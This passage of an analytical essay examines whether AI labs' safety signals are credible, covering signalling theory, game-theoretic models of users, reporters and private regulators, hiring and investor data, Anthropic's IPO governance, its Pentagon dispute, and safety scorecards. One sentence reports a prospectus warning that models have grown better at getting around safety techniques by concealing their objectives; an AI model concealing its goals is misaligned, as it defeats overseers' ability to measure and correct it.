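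Sunk costs can still be evidence that a lab is careful if what it buys is worth more to a careful lab than to a careless one. A testing facility is an example, because a lab that intends to run the tests gets more use out of it. A donation of the same size to a safety charity might look just as generous, but it wouldn't be worth more to a careful lab.

Tying one's hands works only if somebody notices a broken promise and minds. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Investors might likewise forgive a lab for dropping a pledge that was slowing its growth. Reducible costs avoid this problem. Patell and Guest discuss escrow, in which a third party holds the sender's assets and returns them if the sender keeps its word. A lab could in principle deposit the 40 in advance and lose it on breaking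 its framework, even if no customer cared, though someone would still have to discover the breach.

Patell and Guest describe two further problems that apply to a fast-growing company. The first is that a penalty can become too small. If the lab in the example later stands to save 50 by skipping safety work, it will skip the work even if it is certain to be exposed and lose 40. California's maximum fine of $1 million for each violation of a safety framework is tiny beside the $1.75 trillion that Anthropic was worth after its first day of trading, though a violation could also damage a lab's reputation. The second problem is that the sender's intentions can change, because new people take charge or the old ones change their minds. A signal that was honest when a lab had fifty employees may be a poor guide to the same lab's intentions a few years later.

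Their pessimism about tied hands partly concerns a state that has become too powerful for anyone to punish. Labs are not in that position, since they still depend on customers, investors and governments.

### The delay of Claude

In its case study on companies, *Decoding Intentions* compares two attempts to show a commitment to safety. OpenAI published a system card when it launched GPT-4 in 2023. Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot, Claude, until similar products were on the market. Imbrie and colleagues consider the delay the more successful signal, and they count Anthropic's lost revenue as an installment cost. Toner, a co-author, was on OpenAI's board when the report came out in October 2023 and left the following month.

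Delaying its chatbot certainly cost Anthropic more than publishing a document would have. But a careless lab with an equally good chatbot would have lost about the same revenue by waiting, so the size of the loss doesn't distinguish a careful lab from a careless one. If the delay was informative, it was because of what Anthropic gained from it. A lab that wants to avoid setting off a race values the delay itself, whereas a lab that cares only about growth gains only a better reputation, which it might have earned while losing less revenue.

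The signal was also hard to read at the time. A company may hold back a product because it isn't ready or because there isn't enough computing power to serve many users. Outsiders learn the real reason mostly from the company, and usually afterwards.

Anthropic was more open about a later case. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because it was so good at finding ways to attack computer systems. Anthropic gave selected technology partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first. These partners could check whether the model was as capable as Anthropic said, which makes this signal harder to fake than the delay of Claude. It probably also cost Anthropic less, because announcing that a model is too capable to release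 is good advertising, and a lab can still sell access to a limited group.

CSET acknowledges that signals are often noisy. Companies may think about costs differently from the governments watching them, and officials may misread a signal if they don't understand the technology well enough. A company's signals may also contradict each other, as when a lab calls for caution and releases a new model the same week. Transparency can conflict with privacy and security, for example when a lab wants to prove that its model weights are safe from theft.

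### Signals that competition lets survive

Rosenstock calls all this "beneficence signaling", meaning any way in which AI developers express that their technology and their way of building it will benefit society. The deliberately broad definition includes press releases and ethical principles, but also things a company does without meaning to signal anything, because others can draw conclusions from whatever they see.

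A safety signal has to be hard to fake to be useful. Rosenstock points out that a statement of principles may honestly describe what its writers intend and still be useless as a guide to what their company will do. The writers may not control the budget, or may leave. This distinction lets outsiders doubt a safety-founded lab's signal without accusing anyone of lying.

A signal also needs uptake, which means that people have to respond to it in a way that preserves its meaning. Rosenstock uses the example of rice traders to illustrate how meaning wears away. One trader who sells 2 kg of rice as 5 kg does little harm to the word "kilogram", because buyers blame the trader. Small changes to a vaguer measure, such as a "bushel", are easier to get away with. Buyers adjust, traders shrink the measure a little more, and the word stays in use because it still carries some information. "Rigorous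 testing" is far more like "bushel" than "kilogram", so if each lab does slightly less of it than the last, audiences could go on rewarding the phrase for a long time.

New technology can ruin a signal more quickly. University teachers used to treat a competent essay as evidence that a student had learned something, but ChatGPT let students produce one with little effort and without learning the material. Rosenstock suggests that teachers can police students, set work that students can't do well without learning, or get students to care more about learning. Rosenstock thinks the second approach is the most realistic for companies, because they will look for loopholes in any system that relies only on punishment, and nobody knows how to give them better values directly. Applied to an AI lab, this approach would mean asking for results that the lab could not easily produce without running good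 tests.

Finally, careful labs must be able to send the signal and stay competitive. Rosenstock notes that a company can send cheap signals without changing its behaviour, but that expensive ones may be incompatible with competitive success. In the worked example, honest labs gave up publishing when it cost 6. An honest signal can therefore disappear because the labs that send it grow more slowly than their rivals. One solution is to rely on signals that careful labs produce anyway, though this limits the choice. Another is for leading companies to make a signal so normal that rivals have to send it too.

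Repeated dealings also help. Rosenstock and a colleague earlier modelled players who apologise after cheating a partner. Cooperation could last when apologies either required a sacrifice or were hard to fake, but only if the same players met often enough and some were willing to risk trusting an apology.

### Customers who stop checking

The worked example took the chance of exposure as given, but that chance depends on whether anyone investigates, which takes time and money. Several groups of researchers have studied this with evolutionary game theory, which models populations of players who copy the strategies that have earned the most. The players don't need to be clever or cynical, so the method is well suited to studying how competition affects sincere labs.

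*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users and developers who interact for ten rounds. A developer's product is either safe or unsafe throughout. Users have five strategies.

- Use the product every time and never check it.
- Never use it.
- Check every time, and stop using the product if it was unsafe in the previous round.
- Do the same until the product has been safe three times in a row, then trust it and check only a quarter of the time.
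- Check every time, but after three unsafe rounds in a row give up on the product and check only a quarter of the time.

In most of the simulations, a user gains 4 from a safe product and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one. A developer gains 4 when someone uses its product, spends 0.5 to make it safe, and incurs a penalty if people use an unsafe one. With a penalty of 0.1, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from users who never check, while a safe developer earns 3.5. But an unsafe developer sells only once to users who check, so it averages 0.39 per round from them. Developers therefore earn more by making their products safe if enough users check.

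Once developers are safe, checking only lowers a user's payoff. A user who never checks earns the full 4, and one who always checks earns 4 minus the cost of checking. A user who learns to trust checks 4.75 times on average over the ten rounds, and so earns more than one who always checks but less than one who never does. Users therefore copy those who don't check, and unsafe developers find customers again.

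The model has three simple long-run outcomes. In the first, developers are unsafe and nobody uses their products. In the second, developers are unsafe and everybody uses their products, which can last only if an unsafe product is still slightly better for users than no product. In the third, developers are safe and everybody uses their products. This good outcome is stable only if the penalty for unsafe behaviour exceeds the cost of safety. The same condition applies in the worked example, where honesty is a better choice than faking when 40p is greater than 5.

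The cost of checking also affects whether the industry becomes safe. With the penalty at 0.1, well below the cost of safety, developers still became safe in a simulation where checking cost very little. When a check cost 0.5, safety rose and collapsed in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and most users eventually gave up on the products. Bashir and colleagues therefore recommend both meaningful penalties and checking costs low enough that users keep checking.

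In another version of the model, users and developers learned from their own experience instead of copying others. Safety collapsed only at a higher checking cost, because some users kept trying different strategies and there were always a few checking. Those few may protect everyone else. When users experimented 10% of the time, 56% of developers stayed safe even at a checking cost of 2.

It is much less clear that they could do this for AI labs. In the model, a user who pays for a check learns the truth, but a real customer who reads a system card sees only what the lab chose to write. The model also assumes that the harm falls on the user. A bank that uses a chatbot for customer service has no particular reason to find out whether the same AI could help someone build a weapon, because the harm would fall on other people. Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out unequal access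 to information. They also treat all developers as interchangeable, although only a few companies make the leading AI models.

### Reporters as regulators

Most customers will never test an AI model for dangerous abilities, but they may read about tests by others. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, ask whether press coverage could get developers to build AI safely without government penalties. They give a real example. After the news site Vox found that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from criticising the company, OpenAI removed the clauses.

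Users in this model can always adopt a product, never adopt one, or follow one of two media outlets. The good outlet investigates developers and judges them correctly 90% of the time, but it charges its readers. The bad outlet is free, but its verdicts are no more accurate than a coin toss.

In one set of simulations, a developer gained 0.4 from each user and paid 0.2 for safety. If every user followed the good outlet, a safe developer would earn 0.36 − 0.2 = 0.16 and an unsafe one only 0.04. If every user adopted without reading anything, the safe developer would earn 0.2 and the unsafe one 0.4. Good reporting can therefore make safety the more profitable choice, but with these numbers the outlet would have to be right more than 75% of the time, even if everyone followed it.

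When subscriptions succeed in making most developers safe, users again have less reason to keep them. In these simulations, a subscription cost 0.05, a safe product was worth 0.4 to its user and an unsafe one −0.8. These values imply that once about 88% of developers are safe, a user does better by cancelling the subscription and trusting everyone. Unsafe developers then spread until the subscription is worth buying again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues found these cycles in their equations and in simulations of 100 users and 50 developers.

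Reporting failed when it was too inaccurate, when it cost readers too much or when safety cost developers too much. It could also fail because of the starting mix in the industry. In one case, a population with half its developers safe at the start cycled, while one with 45% safe collapsed into unsafe products that nobody used. Of more than a million starting mixtures, 38.6% ended in this collapse. It may not be permanent, since safe development returned in simulations where players occasionally tried something new at random.

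The good outlet in this model investigates because that is what it does. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, let reporters choose between investigating and guessing. A reporter in their model does better by investigating if

y × e × (b + k) > c

where y is the share of users who follow reporters, e is the chance that a guess is wrong, b is the reward for a correct report, k is the damage from a wrong one, and c is the cost of investigating. If everyone follows reporters, half of all guesses are wrong, and b and k are both 1, an investigation is worth up to 1. If only a quarter of users follow them, it is worth 0.25. Accurate reporting collapsed in the simulations when it earned little and mistakes did little damage.

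This is discouraging for rare dangers. If serious accidents almost never happen, a reporter who calls every lab safe will rarely look wrong, so e appears to readers to be close to zero. The cost c is also high when the evidence is inside a company whose staff have signed confidentiality agreements.

Neither model closely describes AI journalism. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues consider only harm to a product's own users, assume that each user follows a single outlet, and leave out political and commercial bias. In practice, readers see many conflicting reports about the same lab, some from people who want to sell them something.

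### Paying regulators when they find nothing

Customers and reporters stop looking for problems when labs seem safe, because they gain nothing from a search that finds none. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) look for a way to pay for those searches by studying a proposal for regulatory markets, in which a government sets safety targets and requires AI companies to hire a private regulator to show that they meet those targets.

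Each regulator in the model chooses whether to be thorough or lax. Being thorough lowers its payoff by 1 but lets it detect an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a lax regulator detects nothing. Companies see which kind of regulator they have before they decide whether to be safe. Some are always safe, some are never safe, and some are safe only under a thorough regulator.

A government could pay regulators a bounty for every unsafe company they catch. It could also use what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, paying every regulator and taking the money back if it discovers that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour. If the payment is 1.2 and companies act safely only when a thorough regulator is watching, regulators earn the following.

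| Payment | Thorough regulator | Lax regulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bounty for each unsafe company caught | −1 | 0 |
| Paid unless it misses unsafe behaviour | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty fails because a thorough regulator deters companies from unsafe behavior and then has nobody to catch, so it gives up and the companies become unsafe again. Under the vigilant incentive, the regulator keeps its money because the companies are behaving safely. Bova and colleagues warn that a reputation system can accidentally turn into a bounty if the regulators who report the most violations get the best ratings and the most work.

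The vigilant incentive didn't make every company safe. Regulators sometimes became complacent, and when companies were unsafe whatever the regulator did, the payment of 1.2 was too small to make thoroughness worthwhile. A larger payment would fix this, but regulators would then also slow companies down when the risk was low enough that society would prefer them to go ahead. In the model, a government regulator that was always thorough removed more of the risk but also caused more of this overregulation. If an accident would hurt many people outside the company, overregulation matters less and generous payments are easier to justify.

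Bova and colleagues make the strong assumptions that the government can force every company to use a regulator and can discover, at least later, what the regulators missed. For a rare catastrophe, that discovery may come too late to be of much use. Their model also has 50 companies and 50 regulators, but in practice one regulator could easily come to depend on a single large lab.

The most fragile assumption may be that companies can tell a thorough regulator from a lax one. A regulator's thoroughness does little to deter companies unless they can recognise it, but companies that can recognise it and are free to choose their regulator have a reason to avoid a thorough one. Bova and colleagues themselves expect that, if the market sets the price, companies will pay more to regulators they think will judge them favourably.

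## Do investors, staff, customers and governments reward the display, the substance or something else?

The worked example assumed that a unit of display adds 0.2 to a lab's growth and a unit of substance subtracts 0.1. The real values are hard to estimate because people choose a lab for many reasons. But there are records of where researchers went to work, what investors paid, and how the US government treated a lab that refused its terms, and these can rule out some explanations.

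### Where researchers go to work

Anthropic has done very well at attracting staff. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) reported figures from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that analyses technology hiring. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had also kept 80% of the people it hired over the previous two years, compared with 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

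If the 8-to-1 ratio compares the number of engineers who moved in each direction, part of it comes from OpenAI's larger size. If OpenAI had four times as many engineers as Anthropic, and engineers at both labs were equally likely to switch, four would move to Anthropic for each one who moved to OpenAI.

Staff retention should be a better guide to a lab's actual safety practices, since the people who stay have seen the lab from inside, but they may stay for reasons unrelated to safety. DeepMind's retention rate was 78%, almost as high as Anthropic's, and DeepMind reportedly bars some researchers from joining a rival for six to twelve months after they leave.

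Newer figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks 20,900 researchers and advanced engineers at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes Zeki Data's analysis of public information from August 2026.

| Lab | Arrivals per departure | Period | Average yearly growth in these staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 22 | 2025 | 152% |
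| OpenAI | 5.7 | 2025 | 97% |
| Meta | 3 | 2025 | – |
| Google DeepMind | about 2 | Third quarter of 2026 | 27% |

Growth explains part of Anthropic's lead, because a lab that grows quickly must hire many more people than it loses. If Anthropic grows by 152% in a year and has 22 arrivals per departure, it loses about 7% of the staff it started with. The same calculation gives about 21% for OpenAI. These figures are rough because the growth rates are averages over several years. If Anthropic still lost 7% a year but grew by only 27%, as DeepMind does, its ratio would be a little under 5. Growth therefore accounts for much of Anthropic's ratio, but its staff do seem to leave less often than OpenAI's.

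It is harder to say why they joined. Five current and former DeepMind employees told Nolan that people were leaving because of cash offers from rivals, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. None of them mentioned safety. Zeki's researchers also pointed to DeepMind's tighter rules on publishing. Of the people who left DeepMind over twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, but 21% went to Meta, which was not founded for the sake of safety. According to SignalFire, Anthropic's employees praise its open debate and the freedom it gives researchers.

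Safety clearly mattered to some staff. Jan Leike, a well-known researcher, moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 and complained that OpenAI was putting "shiny products" first. Others gave up money, which makes their concern harder to fake. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives two examples. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and risked $2 million in shares by refusing to promise not to criticise it. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions of dollars, because he thought it was "gambling with our lives". These people had seen their labs from inside, so their departures are better evidence about substance than a recruit's arrival is, but a handful of cases can't show how common their view is.

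A survey that asked recruits which offers they had turned down, and why, would be more useful than another year of ratios. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 may also help, because anyone can now buy the shares. If recruits keep joining at the same rate, the hope of owning shares before the listing can't have been the main attraction.

### What Anthropic's investors bought

Anthropic filed a draft prospectus for its share sale on 26 October 2026. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains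 the company's unusual share classes in detail.

| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake | Elects a majority of the board |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general shareholder votes, which also decide the remaining board seats |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders, among others | The other 49.9% of general votes |
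| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |

According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust elects four of the seven directors, and the existing trustees choose new trustees. Public shareholders can't outvote either the trust or the founders. The founders alone can't outvote the trust on its four seats, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

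Outsiders had trouble establishing even this much before the listing. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper that found that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. In early October, a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), found no way in the company's charter for shareholders to override the trust without its consent. Any such power therefore had to be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public.

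The founders' 50.1% shows little about safety, because founders who cared only about growth would want control too. The trust shows more, since such founders would presumably prefer not to give most of the board seats to people with no financial stake. But it shows less if founders and staff can overrule it, because they have a great deal of money in the company. Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, worth around $21 billion at the closing price on 20 November. If they keep their pledges to give away 80%, each will still have about $4 billion.

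The trust also has limited powers. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), Anthropic states in the filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. The trustees can replace directors but can't order a delay. The four trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

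### What investors paid for

Investors were very keen to buy Anthropic's shares. The company sold 1.127 billion of them at $83 each, including extra shares for the banks that managed the sale (Anthropic, 2026). The price closed just above $97 on the first day, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026), and fell to $88.91 the next day. Together, the offering and a private sale to seven technology companies raised almost $120 billion before fees.

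Anthropic's record IPO need not have been a reward for safety. Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX set the previous record in June, when it raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). So a company doesn't need a reputation for AI safety to raise money on this scale.

Investors may buy shares with little voting power simply because they expect to make money from companies whose founders keep control, so their willingness to buy does not show that they wanted to protect Anthropic's mission either. Of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with more than one class have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, according to data that Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay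 Ritter.

The private buyers had another reason. Zinner notes that five of the seven, including Google and Nvidia, already sold chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners. By funding Anthropic, these suppliers were partly supporting their own sales. Google's $10 billion and the chipmaker AMD's $2.5 billion also counted towards financing they had already promised.

Growth seems to have mattered more directly. Anthropic's revenue rose 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Investors had hoped for more, and estimates of Anthropic's value on prediction markets fell by about 4%. A single reaction is weak evidence, but this is a rare case in which news about one trait changed the company's expected value.

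The prospectus also hints at what Anthropic thinks investors want. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warns that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. These admissions are surprisingly frank, but companies have a legal reason to make them, because investors find it harder to sue over a risk that the prospectus described. Mowshowitz thinks the filing as a whole plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to bear real costs for safety. If that is right, Anthropic's management expected investors to like a safety mission but dislike paying for it.

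Investors may find out what safety practices cost. Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of that falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. A company with such bills will find it harder to hold back a model for four months than a small research lab would. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) urges investors to ask whether the people who can pause a release would still have that authority after a missed revenue target. Sarah Kreps, a Cornell professor interviewed in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), similarly expects the real test to come when public benefit becomes costly. Ortutay also reports that experts think Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure that benefit.

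### Money for a lab with no product

Safe Superintelligence looks like a purer case of investors backing a promise and the people who made it. They had put in $7 billion when the company had no product and little public safety work to judge it by, so they couldn't have been paying for revenue or for a model that customers liked.

The founders' reputations may explain most of the money. Ilya Sutskever is one of the most respected researchers in AI, and other famous researchers have raised large sums without putting safety in the company's name. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game-playing system AlphaGo, left to start Ineffable Intelligence and raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round, at a valuation of $5.1 billion. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried about AI destroying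 humanity. Investors seem willing to back a famous researcher whatever the researcher thinks about the danger.

Sutskever has raised more money than Silver, and his company's safety mission may have contributed to the difference. His part in OpenAI's success or his two extra years of fundraising may also have contributed. The mission may have helped him raise money indirectly, by attracting staff. OpenAI reportedly offered some employees bonuses of more than $2 million, and additional shares worth $20 million or more, to keep them from joining him, which suggests it thought they might leave.

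### What customers will pay for

On the cover of its prospectus, Anthropic presents safety as a reason for its legal structure and its trust, not as a reason to buy its products. But its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Fortune that the company had found "synergies" between its safety work and making models that appeal to businesses, because "businesses value trust and reliability".

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) offers a theoretical model of when this would be true. One lab sells access to its AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. When the chatbot makes a mistake, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or is fined, while the lab loses nothing directly. Events happen in this order.

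1. The lab decides how much safety training to give the model, which benefits every agency.
2. Each agency negotiates a fee with the lab.
3. Each agency decides how much further safety training to pay for, which benefits only itself.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell.

Safety training lowers the expected cost of accidents, so a safer agency can profitably sell more, partly by taking business from its rival. Suppose two agencies offer services that are partial substitutes (0.5 on Tsoy's scale, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical), and safety training cuts an agency's total cost per sale, including accidents and fees, from 0.4 to 0.3. Tsoy's profit formula then gives these results, with each agency's original profit set to 100 and the cost of the training left out.

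| Who pays for the training | Agency A's profit | Agency B's profit | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Only A | 149 | 89 | 239 |
| Both | 136 | 136 | 272 |

Agency A would pay up to 49 for training that raises the agencies' combined profit by only 39, because some of its gain comes at B's expense. Once A has paid, B gains 47 by doing the same. Tsoy finds that competition generally leads such firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, so in this case competition helps safety.

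The lab has a weaker incentive because it doesn't capture the whole benefit of a safer model. Such a model is worth more to the agencies, so the lab can negotiate higher fees. But if some safety training costs the lab 6, saves the agencies 10 and raises their fees by 5, the lab won't do it, even though the lab and the agencies together would gain 4. Tsoy finds that the lab may therefore invest too little in safety. A legal minimum for safety would raise investment, but a very strict one would cut profits and might slow adoption or drive the lab out of the market.

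The agencies in the earlier example reward substance directly, because they lose money when the AI fails and because Tsoy's model assumes they know how safe it is. That assumption is reasonable for common errors. An agency whose chatbot handles a million conversations a month will see about 100 cases a month of an error that happens once in 10,000 conversations. It would expect to see a once-in-a-billion failure only once every 83 years, so it would have to rely on what the lab said about it. Tsoy limits the model to lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks, where the agencies wouldn't bear most of the harm anyway.

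So Amodei could be right about synergies even if customers don't care about the dangers that led the founders to leave OpenAI. Mowshowitz's account of Anthropic's weaker third quarter fits this. He blames customers' dislike of several versions of Claude, problems over data retention with another model, and an impressive new model from OpenAI. These reasons concern how useful the products were and what happened to customers' data. If customers had chosen mainly by reputation for safety, a few disappointing versions of Claude should have mattered less.

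### The Pentagon punishes a refusal

In the clearest case of an audience responding to a costly safety position, the US government punished the lab that took it. Anthropic had refused to give the government permission to use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that treats a supplier as a threat to national security.

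Courts have disagreed about the government's parallel designations of Anthropic under two different laws. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals court ruled for the government. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic wants all of the appeals court's judges to reconsider.

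Anthropic told investors that the dispute could seriously harm its reputation however the case ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. It also warned that its views on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*). It might face investigations, lose government contracts or have trouble getting visas for its staff. It expects to keep speaking out on AI policy anyway.

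Outsiders can learn more from the refusal than from a published principle. A lab that wanted only to look responsible could have kept its public limits on surveillance and weapons but quietly waived them in the contract. It would have kept its image and the customer, at least until somebody leaked the contract. Any lab that refused would have lost the same business, so, as with the delay of Claude, the evidence is in what Anthropic stood to gain. It must have valued the limits themselves, or the reputation it would get for keeping them, more than the government's goodwill.

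The Pentagon objected to a supplier telling it how to use a product, not to careful testing. Other government bodies help labs test their models, so the Pentagon's objection doesn't show that governments punish safety work in general. Politics may also have played a part. Trump attacked Amodei personally in September, and Anthropic's prospectus mentions criticism from influential political figures. A company with the same limits on use and better political connections might have kept its contracts.

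The punishment didn't stop Anthropic from completing the largest share sale in history nine months later. Nobody knows how much more the company would have been worth without the dispute, or whether its refusal attracted customers and recruits who admired it. But a smaller lab that depended on government contracts might not have survived the same decision, and its founders would know that when making it.

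### Are warnings of danger just marketing?

Some critics think labs gain from talking about danger. Alexander, who blogs often about AI, describes three versions of this criticism. One is that the warnings are advertising, because an AI that could kill everyone must be clever enough to do office work. Another is that they distract the public from present harms such as plagiarism. The most popular is regulatory capture, in which companies use talk of danger to get rules that keep out competitors.

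Alexander thinks all three are clearly false and gives three replies. The first is that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, left Google in 2023 to warn about the danger full-time.

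His second reply is that the companies' leaders held these views before they had companies to promote. In October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and when he didn't work in technology, Amodei took part in a long debate about how to deal with the risk from superintelligence. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that he worried about how to get a growing number of AI organisations to cooperate on safety.

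The third reply is that such a plot would be very stupid, and the evidence from 2026 gives this some support. If warnings of catastrophe were good advertising, one might expect Anthropic to emphasise them when selling shares, but Mowshowitz found that it did the opposite. A company seeking favours from the government would also be unlikely to choose a fight with the Pentagon.

Alexander's replies are strong against the accusation that company leaders invented their fears, but weaker against the possibility that sincere warnings also benefit the companies. Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview, for example, could be both true and good publicity. The survey also doesn't show that any particular lab is careful, since a careless lab can sell the same dangerous technology that worries the experts.

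The charge of regulatory capture is hard to settle from motives alone. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing to mean that it will accept outside evaluators even if other labs don't, but expects the whole industry to adopt its other proposals for slowing down. A careful lab has a good reason to ask for this, because a rule that slows every lab equally wouldn't put it behind its rivals. A careless lab might ask for the same rule if it thought the rule would never pass. If the rule did pass, $10 million in compliance costs would hardly matter to a company with revenue of $16.8 billion a quarter but could ruin a start-up. The contents of the proposed rule are a better test. Capture is a poor explanation if the rule exempts small developers and puts the heaviest duties on the labs that asked for it.

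Founders' early beliefs also don't settle whether selection shaped who leads the labs. Many people worried about AI in 2013, and only a few of them now run leading labs. Those few had to persuade investors and recruits to join them, and their success may have depended on their willingness to build quickly. Alexander's account suggests how this could happen inside a lab. Page Hedley, whom Amodei had hired as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser, proposed in 2017 that labs form a coalition to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder, kept replying, "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" In Alexander's telling, Amodei led the faction that put safety first, and Brockman's side usually won.

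## How well do public safety scores measure what labs actually do?

Several groups now publish safety scores for AI companies, but a score based on what labs publish may be only another form of display. If the scores measured substance, recruits and investors looking for careful labs could choose those with high scores, and researchers could use the scores to estimate r, the correlation between display and substance.

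### Scores based on company documents

The White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from fifteen AI companies in 2023, and Apple signed up in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting what the models could do. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept their commitments.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each indicator, they looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator. They agreed in 76% of cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

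Wang and colleagues put the average score at 52%. OpenAI came top with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (One passage in the paper gives 22.9%, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks.)

A zero means that the search found no adequate public document. Wang and colleagues ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, partly so that each company would control its own score. Yet only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company that guarded its weights superbly but published nothing about it would score zero, while one with weaker defences that it described well online could score 67%, the highest score any company received. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that at least one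 company had met each of the security indicators, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves. That is a good reason to ask for more disclosure, but a company's silence still isn't evidence that its security is poor.

The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-generated content. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, so they had nothing to watermark, but they mostly got full marks anyway. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%. That is still the best result for any commitment, and it seems to support the idea that labs follow through where people can see them, though less strongly than a 92% average would.

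Some indicators measured little more than display. All 16 companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they all belonged to the same government-run consortium. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them.

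The indicator on trust and safety teams came closer to measuring what labs actually do, because a company had to show that its team had adequate resources or real authority. Only Google and Inflection passed, and OpenAI failed despite having the best overall score.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. This may be because companies that take safety seriously join the forum. However, the members are also some of the largest companies, with plenty of people to write documents, and the forum publishes guidance that helps them do so.

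Stelling and colleagues used an even narrower set of documents, scoring only the safety frameworks of twelve companies and leaving out system cards and research papers. They scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving less credit for "may" than for "will". The criteria fell into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible.

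Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33% and Cohere, in last place, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best-scoring policy on every criterion would score 54%, so most frameworks fall well short of what other companies have already put in writing. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

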